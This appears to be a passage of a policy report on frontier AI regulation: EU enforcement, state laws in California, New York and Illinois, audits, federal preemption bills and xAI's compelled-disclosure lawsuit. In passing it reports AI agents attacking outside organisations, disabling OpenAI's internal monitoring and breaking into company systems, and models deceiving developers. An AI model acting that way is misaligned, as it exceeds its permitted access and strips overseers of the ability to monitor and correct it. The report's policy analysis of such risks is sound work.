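The complaint about burden is harder to assess, because neither Meta nor xAI put a figure on it. The work is substantial, since developers must keep up with the best available testing methods and explain their results in detail. Suppose it requires 50 extra specialists at €500,000 each per year. That would total €25 million a year, which is 0.25% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of €10 billion but 25% for one with revenue of €100 million. A cost near this would matter little to the largest developers but a great deal to a start-up whose model passes the compute threshold.

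The code lets smaller companies give less detail in their Model Reports. It also lets any developer cover several closely related models in one report or refer to information it has already sent.

Large developers also did some of this work before the code existed. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft of the code with the published policies of more than a dozen companies. For most of the safety and security measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies. This weakens the claim that the code's requirements are unfamiliar to the industry. Compliance could still be expensive, because a sentence about testing in a company's policy may describe much less work than the code requires.

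### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information, inspect models, impose fines, and order companies to reduce risks, restrict a model or recall it. The maximum fine for a company with $10 billion in annual turnover is $300 million, 300 times California's maximum for a single violation.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In an interview, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the office wanted to know how developers prevented people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored the use of released models. She confirmed that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests but did not name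 them (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). A company that ignores a request can receive a second one and then a fine.

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, warned in September that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. The names of two companies became public in October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising reporting by Euronews, says the AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on outside organisations, after finding that the documents they had disclosed voluntarily were insufficient.

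In November, the Commission asked both companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists the questions: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed in response, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. As of early December, the Commission had not announced a fine or a recall.

Amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed the act's rules on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. They did not postpone the Commission's new powers over general-purpose models.

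### Whether a regulator can replace public scrutiny

Confidentiality allows a developer to disclose things that it could not safely publish. A description of a safeguard's limitations would help attackers, a six-month research plan would help rivals, and samples from a test on biological weapons might contain dangerous instructions. SB 53 addresses this problem by letting companies publish summaries and redact them, while the EU restricts who can read the full version.

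A regulator can also ask follow-up questions, and the AI Office can seek a fine for an inadequate answer without first proving that the company's safety measures were deficient. If Euronews is right that the companies' voluntary disclosures were insufficient, the office needed this power. A company may still be guarded in private, because what it admits to the AI Office could lead to a recall.

Confidentiality prevents outsiders from checking the regulator's work. Nobody outside the AI Office can compare Model Reports the way the Midas Project compared OpenAI's public documents. If officials overlook a missing test, no journalist or rival can point it out. If they notice a serious problem and decide not to act, the public may never find out.

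Both failures are plausible. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 people in July, and *The New York Times* later reported about 40 in the AI safety unit. The experts who led the work of drafting the chapter wanted that unit to have 100. They also wanted the Commission to offer higher pay and hire faster, as the UK's AI Security Institute does, because the same candidates could work for OpenAI or Google.

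Political will is also in doubt. The newspaper found that fears about Europe's competitiveness had slowed the act's implementation, and that the Commission's leaders had not decided whether to regulate AI more strictly. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, said enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. It is too early to conclude that the AI Office will not act. By December it had held its powers for only four months, and it had used them within the first month. But so far it has asked about attacks that were already public.

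Several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell signed an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk also summarises. They point to a further weakness, which is that the most demanding duties depend on what developers say about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Full access to a company's reports is of limited use if the regulator cannot tell whether they are true.

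The AI Office has opened channels for complaints from the public and for whistleblowers, which may bring it information that companies leave out. The public does not learn through these channels what the office does with that information. The Commission could publish how many Model Reports and incident reports it receives, how many arrive late and how often it asks for changes. This would make its work easier to judge without revealing trade secrets. California's act already requires something similar for incidents.

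## Costs, audits and conflicting laws in New York, Illinois and Congress

Developers that write Model Reports for the European Union have already gathered most of the information that American states require. Critics of the state laws still argue that the paperwork costs too much, especially for young companies, and that the cost grows with each state that passes its own version. New York and Illinois have passed their own laws since California passed SB 53, and some members of Congress want one federal law to replace all three.

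### How far the three state laws differ

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. That version went well beyond disclosure. It would have barred developers from releasing a model with an "unreasonable" risk of causing more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025).

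Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts. She had already agreed changes with the legislature, and on 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act close to California's law. The amendments removed the release ban. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

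Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the law's main addition as a yearly audit by an independent third party. The table compares SB 53 with the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

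| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | The same, with an exemption for academic research at accredited universities | The same as California |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from having good reason to believe an incident occurred | 72 hours, as in New York |
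| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | The same as New York |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years, with a fee | Every year, with a fee |
| Third-party audit | None | None | Every year |
| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

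New York and Illinois also copied California's definition of a critical safety incident. Their shorter deadlines would not have applied to the Hugging Face attack if, as California concluded, it was not such an incident.

Lawyers disagree about whether the three laws amount to one standard or several. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard. Levi and colleagues see an "emerging patchwork". The law firm Wiley objects in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that New York's 72-hour deadline creates "another unique state standard".

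For now, none of the three laws in California, New York and Illinois forbids what another requires, so a company can comply with all of them by following the strictest rule on each point. For example, a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours will also meet California's deadline. The remaining differences mostly mean extra administration. Illinois requires risk summaries in a machine-readable format, for instance, and New York requires a framework to describe the company's methods "in detail".

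The laws could still diverge. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can add reporting requirements by regulation, without a vote in the legislature. Three attorneys general will also enforce companies' loosely worded promises, and they may disagree about what a phrase like "appropriate safeguards" requires. OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project depended on wording of this kind.

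### What compliance costs

Critics mostly describe the cost of compliance without giving figures. Perault, in *AI Model Facts*, an essay for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), says that complying with disclosure laws can be "extraordinarily expensive" because companies face penalties for errors and omissions. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, warns of "inflexible compliance costs" from audits. Neither estimates the cost of a safety framework, a transparency report or an audit, so their claims about cost can't be checked.

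Revenue still gives a rough sense of how large compliance costs would have to be to matter. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the level at which the fuller duties begin, 1% of revenue is $5 million a year. If a specialist costs $400,000 a year, that would pay for twelve working full-time on compliance. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, 1% would pay for 250. Revenue is an imperfect measure, since an AI company can have high sales and still lose money, but it is hard to see how these laws could require 250 full-time specialists.

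New York and Illinois also divide the cost of running their laws among large developers. If a state spent $5 million a year and five companies split the bill equally, each would pay $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for a company at the revenue threshold. The fees would become a serious expense only if many states charged them or a state built a much larger regulator.

The major developers also already did much of the writing for their voluntary safety frameworks and model cards. But Phillips-Robins and Singer noted in July 2025 that no major developer was publishing risk assessments of the models it used internally. The regular summaries of internal risk are therefore probably new work for most companies, as are the reporting channels for whistleblowers.

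A document also becomes more expensive once it is legally binding, because lawyers have to check each sentence and managers have to make sure that staff comply. This is the strongest part of Perault's argument, but the expense comes from making promises enforceable, and a law that avoided it would leave companies free to ignore their own frameworks.

### Small developers

Perault is mainly concerned about start-ups, which a16z invests in and calls "Little Tech". A large platform may have thousands of lawyers and a start-up none. If both must produce the same documents, the work takes up a larger share of the start-up's time and money, and the market becomes more concentrated. Perault also fears that start-ups will have to disclose safety data in one state and copyright information in another.

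This is a reasonable objection to some of the proposals he discusses, which include warning labels and disclosures about training data. It is much weaker against SB 53 and its two successors, which exempt frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue from the most demanding duties, including the audit in Illinois. The main paperwork for these developers is to provide a few basic facts about each new model.

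Those facts resemble the ones that Perault himself would make compulsory. His alternative, a fact sheet called "AI Model Facts", would give a model's release date, supported languages, training-data cutoff date and scores on standard tests, along with the company's location and a link to its terms of service. SB 53's list also includes the first two. Perault would require the sheet from every developer of a base model, meaning one not adapted from someone else's, while SB 53 applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. His proposal would therefore place a disclosure duty on more start-ups than the California law does.

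*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that the research group Epoch AI was tracking only three models above that threshold as of May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The real number is probably higher, because developers seldom publish how much computing power they use, and Anthropic, which is not on the list, has written a framework to comply with SB 53. Even so, the companies with the fuller duties are among the best-funded in the world.

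CCIA, by contrast, says that SB 53 and the original RAISE Act wrongly focused on large developers, because a small company could build a model that is just as dangerous. Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047. CCIA is right about the gap, but closing it would impose on small companies the costs that Perault wants to spare them. A Michigan bill would compromise by covering developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for one model and $100 million on all their models over a year. According to CSIS, the bill's sponsors seem to have had in mind cheap but capable models like DeepSeek's R1.

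CCIA also worries about openly shared models, which anyone can modify. It says SB 53 does not make clear where the original developer's duties end once an unrelated company has substantially changed a model. The legislature could fix that with a one-sentence amendment, which would be worth passing.

### OpenAI's change of position

Critics also argue that disclosure laws protect the companies that already lead the market. OpenAI's statements support both sides. In 2025 it lobbied against SB 53 and wrote to Newsom about the burden on smaller companies: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." On 21 August 2026, it asked California to strengthen the law. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that no major AI developer had previously asked for changes to the act.

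OpenAI wants rules requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to protect themselves better against models that get around internal security. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI company AI Squared, said such rules could create a "moat" around established companies, since newer ones would have to pay for more staff and monitoring technology. He added that the rules might be necessary anyway.

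OpenAI had a commercial reason to ask, because a legal duty would make its rivals spend money on security too. It was already strengthening its own security after the Hugging Face attack, at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research". The request also came when the company badly needed to look responsible. But the attack cannot fully explain its change of mind, because OpenAI had already endorsed the state laws as the basis of a national standard. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, written before Pritzker signed SB 315, says that OpenAI called this approach "reverse federalism".

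Whether the rules would protect large developers from competition depends on who has to follow them. If California applied them only to large frontier developers, they would raise costs for Google, Anthropic and Meta, which can afford them, and exempt start-ups until their revenue passed $500 million. Kimura's warning would be much more persuasive if the rules applied to every frontier developer. Monitoring thousands of agents takes computing power as well as staff, so it costs far more than writing a framework.

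The wording of the request is as suspect as the motive. According to Constantin, OpenAI would define a serious incident as conduct that could bypass an outside organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face but apparently not agents that disabled OpenAI's internal monitoring or broke into the company's own systems, although both could be signs of a more dangerous problem.

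### Why Illinois required audits

Audit requirements failed in California and New York before Illinois adopted one. According to CSIS, New York's bill originally required audits, but legislators removed the requirement in the face of industry opposition, as also happened in California.

By 2026, California and New York had already enacted disclosure duties, so these were no longer controversial and supporters in Illinois could concentrate on verification. MultiState also reports that "a key voice in the debate" unexpectedly backed the Illinois bill, which then passed by a wide margin. The legislature postponed the audits until 2028, giving would-be auditors about a year and a half to prepare. California's deleted clause had offered them even longer, so the weaker opposition in Illinois probably mattered more than the delay.

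CCIA argued that audits would add cost "without increasing safety". But an auditor could settle questions that outsiders cannot, such as whether Google's Deep Think update really ran on an existing model.

### What an auditor would check in Illinois

Under SB 315, a large developer must hire an auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the act's rules on safety frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and truthful statements. The auditor must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes away.

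The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material departures and the reasons for them, and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. The lead auditor must sign the report. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

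The audit tests whether a company followed its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework should pass easily, as Gallagher warned. The audit does not expressly cover the separate duty to report critical safety incidents. An auditor would examine how a company identifies and responds to incidents, because the framework has to describe this, but need not check whether the company reported each one to the state. Yet Illinois will accept a federal law as a substitute for its own only if that law requires audits of incident reporting.

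The rules on auditor independence are fairly strict. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the following year. Illinois has no equivalent of the independent board in American accounting that Gallagher pointed to.

The act does not license auditors. They must have "demonstrated competence" and experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could qualify by hiring AI researchers, and a research organisation like METR by learning to run compliance audits. METR might have to give up free access to a developer's models, because the act does not specify whether such access counts as a financial interest. Auditors must also follow "generally accepted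 auditing standards", but these were developed for financial accounts, and there is no agreed equivalent for AI safety.

The penalty for skipping an audit may be too small to deter companies. Suppose a thorough audit costs $4 million. If the courts treated each missing audit as one violation, a company that refused to hire an auditor would risk a penalty of at most $1 million the first time and $3 million the next, so it would save money both times. The rest of the deterrent would have to come from public embarrassment and pressure from investors and customers.

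Developers may hire auditors well before 2028. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to do so by 31 December 2026. The agreement is part of a "nonbinding accord" with the Trump administration, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The agreement could show whether enough competent auditors exist, and these companies will find it harder to argue that audits are impractical. It does not give the public a right to read the audit results.

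### The federal campaign against state laws

The Trump administration's main objection to state AI laws is that companies should not have to follow many different sets of rules. It prefers preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

The administration then tried to act without Congress. According to CSIS, a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined restrictions on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the task force would have to persuade judges. Despite the order, New York finalised the RAISE Act in March 2026 and Illinois passed SB 315. Also in March, the White House recommended that Congress pass a light national framework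 and preempt "cumbersome" state laws.

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a compromise, the draft Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. In exchange, it would have created federal duties modelled on the state laws. The representatives argued that risks from AI "don't stop at state lines" (quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

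Some of those duties were stronger than California's. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that large developers would have needed an audit every six months from a federally licensed organisation, which would also have judged whether their precautions were adequate. Auditors in Illinois judge only whether a company complied. Developers would have had to report incidents even if they caused no injury, so the draft could have covered an attack like the one on Hugging Face. However, it omitted models that deceive their developers, and it kept California's 15-day deadline. Penalties could have reached $1 million per violation per day.

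The draft partly addresses the fear that Congress would copy SB 53 and prevent states from improving on it, because it would have raised the national standard on audits. But states would have lost the power to respond to new dangers for three years, and frontier AI changes a great deal in that time. The line between developing a model and releasing it is also unclear. SB 53's duty to publish a report on release might have survived while its rules on internal use did not, and companies and states would probably have spent much of the three years arguing in court about where the line falls.

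Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Trahan had already faced "significant pushback" over preemption. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies. The sponsors never formally introduced the draft.

### Rival bills in Congress

In July, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. It would have set national standards for transparency, audits and incident reports, varying by developer size, to avoid "a patchwork of state regulations", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By mid-September, House committees had approved eleven AI bills, but the full House had voted on none of them, according to Saxena's *11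 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill to legislators in October. After it leaked, Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release harder to prevent. That is a critic's judgement, but it is a reason not to assume that a company that supports disclosure will also support the measures that follow.

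By December the debate had moved away from preemption. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte has not formally joined, would set no binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside companies.

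These bills have little chance of passing soon in their present form. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

### California's AB 1

On 7 December 2026 California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would rewrite SB 53 as the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review and Enforcement Act, or ASSURE Act. The bill would require developers to assess and address severe threats before using a model internally and before releasing it. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the Office of Emergency Services could order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release. Attorney General Rob Bonta is a sponsor.

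AB 1 also handles verification differently from Illinois. The state would assign evaluators to large frontier developers, so companies could not choose a lenient one. In *RTFB*, a detailed reading of the bill, Mowshowitz (2026), who supports it, describes these evaluators as "embedded" in the companies. Their presence would give the state a much better chance of learning about warning signs like those OpenAI saw in May, but the state would need to find enough qualified people and keep them independent of the staff they work beside.

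The bill would lower the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, the level at which the European Union presumes systemic risk. Epoch figures reported by CSIS suggest that this would add about fifteen models to the three already above California's limit. The lower threshold would partly solve the problem of powerful models escaping the law because they were trained efficiently. It would also make the burden on smaller developers a more serious concern than under SB 53, particularly if the legislature extended expensive duties to companies below the revenue threshold.

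Mowshowitz expects opponents to call AB 1 a gift to the leading developers. He replies that its meaningful restrictions fall on those companies and would put them at a disadvantage. He is probably right about the evaluators and emergency orders, because a start-up not subject to them could work faster. The bill's more immediate legal risk is that the next Congress could revive the preemption clause in the Great American AI Act. California could then lose the power to enforce much of AB 1 shortly after passing it.

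## xAI's lawsuit over compelled disclosure and trade secrets

Even if Congress leaves state disclosure laws alone, the courts could strike them down. On 29 December 2025, xAI sued to block AB 2013, California's training-data disclosure law. It argues that the law exceeds the US Constitution's limits on the government's power to make companies speak and to take their property. Swift (2026), writing for the legal news service MLex, calls the case the first constitutional challenge to a state AI transparency law to reach a federal appeals court.

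No developer appears to have sued over SB 53 or the similar laws in New York and Illinois. xAI has not, even though some of its models exceed SB 53's compute threshold. Its lawsuit over AB 2013 is therefore the closest thing to a test of those laws.

### xAI's three claims

AB 2013 applies to any developer that offers a generative AI system to Californians, even for free. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of the data used to develop the system, covering twelve topics. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, roughly how many data points they contain, when the developer collected them, and whether they contain copyrighted work or personal information. The requirement covers models released since January 2022, more than two years before the state enacted the law.

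xAI says this violates the First Amendment, which protects a right to stay silent as well as a right to speak. It also argues that California is trying to influence what its chatbot, Grok, says by exposing supposed bias in the training data.

The second claim relies on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without compensation. xAI says that its choice of data is a trade secret and would lose its value if rivals could read about it. Swift reports that xAI likens the information to the formula for Coca-Cola, while the law's supporters call it only an "ingredient label". According to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*, xAI cites lawsuits involving OpenAI and Perplexity in which courts let only lawyers see training data. Those cases are good evidence that the data is valuable, but AB 2013 requires only a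 description of it.

xAI's remaining claim is that the law is too vague to follow, because it does not define "dataset" or "data point" or specify how detailed a summary must be.

California replies that consumers need accurate information to choose between AI products, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. The state also wants the courts to apply the most lenient of the three tests they use for compelled speech.

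### How courts judge compelled speech

*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains the three tests, two of which are named after Supreme Court cases.

| Test | When courts apply it | What the state must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone says | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | The law fails |
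| *Central Hudson*, or intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary | Uncertain |
| *Zauderer* | Commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | The law survives |

In *Zauderer* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to make him mention that they might still owe court costs. The statement was plainly true, and the advertisement was misleading without it. Judges disagree about whether the lenient test the Court applied also covers companies that have misled nobody.

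The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., read *Zauderer* narrowly in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015). Congress had required public companies to investigate whether minerals in their products had financed armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Companies that could not rule this out had to state, in a report to the Securities and Exchange Commission and on their websites, that the products had "not been found to be" conflict free. The court struck down the required statement by two votes to one. It held that *Zauderer* covered only advertising and labels at the point of sale, and that the phrase in any case made companies confess to moral guilt. The duties to investigate and file a report survived.

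In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from California and other western states, blocked the part of a California law that would have required social media platforms to report how they defined and dealt with categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court held that the required reports were not commercial speech, because they made companies take positions on politically charged subjects, and applied strict scrutiny. But Sokhansanj and Arnold note that the judges suggested a state could require companies to disclose their existing moderation policies.

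Both courts objected to making a company express a judgement, not to reporting itself. The judgement concerned the company's own guilt in one case and contested political categories in the other.

### The rulings on AB 2013

In January 2026 xAI asked for a preliminary injunction to stop California from enforcing AB 2013 against it during the lawsuit. To get one, xAI had to show that it would probably win the case. Federal district judge Jesus Bernal denied the request on 4 March. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism that xAI had resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

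The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the order. Bernal found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare AI models on the market. He rejected the theory about bias, noting that the language xAI relied on came from a labor federation that supported the bill, not from the law. He was also unpersuaded that the law was vague, since it lists what a summary must contain and xAI used the word "dataset" in its own complaint without difficulty.

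The free-speech ruling was closer than the result suggests. Bernal was inclined to think that AB 2013 would pass the *Zauderer* test, but he applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test because the Supreme Court has mostly used *Zauderer* for misleading advertisements. Under *Central Hudson*, he wrote, xAI had a "distinct possibility of prevailing" later. Evidence might show that general summaries do little for consumers, or that the state could have achieved its purpose with a narrower law.

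xAI appealed. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that the company asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 November to reverse Bernal's decision, and that the court had published no ruling by 28 November. AB 2013 remains in force in the meantime.

The appeal's effect on SB 53 will depend on the grounds of the decision. Transformer warns that a broad free-speech ruling for xAI could endanger all three states' frontier AI laws, whereas a ruling on trade secrets or vagueness would threaten them less. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which filed a brief supporting California, told Transformer that he expects the state to win. He worries more immediately that companies will keep asking for injunctions, so that laws start and stop unpredictably while models become more powerful.

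### Emissions figures and climate predictions

The Ninth Circuit has since ruled on business groups' challenge to two California climate laws, a case that may be a better guide to SB 53 than xAI's own. On 9 November 2026 a divided panel let the state require large companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, but blocked it from requiring them to report emissions from sources such as suppliers. The panel also blocked a separate law requiring companies to publish reports on their financial risk from climate change.

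WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court treated disclosure of a company's own emissions as commercial speech because those emissions are facts about its operations that matter to investors. The requirement probably passed intermediate scrutiny, partly because studies showed that mandatory reporting had reduced emissions by about 7% to 8%.

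The climate-risk reports probably failed strict scrutiny. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court objected that companies would have to predict uncertain events, such as future legislation and lawsuits, and judge how climate change should affect their business. California could instead have encouraged voluntary disclosure or regulated emissions directly.

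The ruling was preliminary, and the losing parties could ask a larger panel or the Supreme Court to review it. If the ruling stands, it should help California against xAI, because a summary of training data is much closer to an emissions figure than to a forecast.

### SB 53 under the same tests

No court has ruled on SB 53, so the results in this table are inferences from the other cases.

| Duty under SB 53 | Closest comparison | Likely result |
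|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a model | Training-data summaries | Probably lawful |
| Publish a safety framework | Existing moderation policies in *X Corp.* | Probably lawful |
| Publish factual test results | A company's own emissions | Probably lawful |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Climate-risk reports | Doubtful |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Reports on risks to children | Doubtful |
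| Report critical safety incidents to the state | A company's own emissions | Probably lawful |

*X Corp.* suggests that a state may require a company to describe its own policy, and a safety framework is mostly such a description. The state chose the topics, though, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control, which some people consider fanciful. But the act is easier to defend in court because it gives companies freedom in how they write their frameworks, which also allows them to be vague.

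Developers must also justify material changes to their frameworks, which means giving reasons as well as facts. That does not necessarily make the requirement unconstitutional. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts have applied the lenient *Zauderer* test to a federal rule that made companies explain why they bought back their own shares.

The transparency report is harder to defend because it mixes facts about a product, such as "The model broke into eight of ten test networks," with forecasts, such as "The model is unlikely to contribute to more than 50 deaths." A court could treat the forecasts like a climate-risk report. The Ninth Circuit has also rejected mandatory cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about the danger. Scientists disagree at least as much about AI catastrophes.

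California would have good replies. The cancer warnings made companies repeat the state's view, but under SB 53 a developer can write that it considers the risk negligible. The assessment also concerns the developer's own product, not the future of climate policy. California could also say that it is asking for an existing document rather than a new opinion, because the act requires a summary of assessments that the developer carries out under its own framework. This last reply is weaker than it looks, because the act also requires the framework to explain how the developer will test for catastrophic risk.

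If a court nevertheless applied strict scrutiny, California could easily show a compelling interest in preventing mass deaths, but it would struggle more to show that it had no less restrictive option. The legislature found that voluntary reports were inconsistent, which gives the state some reason not to rely on them but doesn't explain why it couldn't regulate the danger directly. California might therefore find it easier to defend a ban on releasing dangerous models, like the one in SB 1047, than a duty to publish an opinion about how dangerous they are.

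That result would be awkward for people who support disclosure as the more modest option, though a ban might also face a free-speech challenge. In a separate suit against Colorado's AI Act, described in Baker Botts' *xAI sues to enjoin Colorado's AI Act before June 30 effective date* (2026), xAI argues that the state violates the First Amendment by making it alter Grok's training and outputs.

In the emissions case, California could cite measured reductions in pollution, but nobody has comparable figures for how much AI disclosure reduces catastrophic risk.

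### Confidential reports and the First Amendment

Sending a risk assessment to an agency instead of publishing it may not solve the compelled-speech problem. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made online services assess the risks their products posed to children, holding that it forced businesses to "opine" on harmful content. The court applied strict scrutiny even though the assessments were confidential and went to the attorney general only on request.

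SB 53's quarterly summaries also have the weakest claim to count as commercial speech. Courts usually justify the gentler tests for such speech by pointing to a customer or investor who needs the information, but the summaries cover models that only the developer's staff use. Nobody is buying those models, and their internal use is also why outsiders know least about them. An American state that copied the European Union's Model Reports, which argue in detail that the risks are acceptable, could face the same objection.

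A court might well disagree. Governments routinely collect confidential information from banks and drug makers, and few judges would want to call that practice into doubt. The children's law also concerned harmful online content, so its assessments involved what people may say and read. An assessment of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon raises less of that concern.

Incident reports are safer from legal challenge because they mainly describe something that has already happened, and employers have long had to report serious accidents. The weak point of the reporting requirement is vagueness. The act's condition for reporting deception by a model, "materially increased catastrophic risk", is much less clear than the term "dataset", so a company facing a penalty for failing to report could argue that it had no way to know the rule applied.

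The Ninth Circuit's rulings do not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, so similar duties could survive in one state and fail in another. If a court struck down only the risk assessments in SB 53, it would also have to decide whether the rest of the act could stand. The district court must now decide the same question about California's emissions law.

### Whether redaction protects trade secrets

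The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Monsanto had given the federal government data about its pesticides. The court ruled that disclosing the data could be a taking if Monsanto had submitted it while the law promised confidentiality, but not if the company already knew that the government might release it.

In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) points out that the law's application to older models could strengthen xAI's claim, since the company built some of them before it could have known about the duty to disclose. SB 53 is less exposed to this argument because its publication duties apply to current frameworks and new releases, so developers know the terms in advance.

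xAI must also show that AB 2013 would make it reveal something valuable. OpenAI and Anthropic have already posted summaries, which Sokhansanj describes as general, OpenAI's especially so. If the attorney general accepts those, xAI could presumably write something equally general and keep its secrets. But this defence has a price for California, because the less a summary reveals, the harder it is to argue that it helps consumers.

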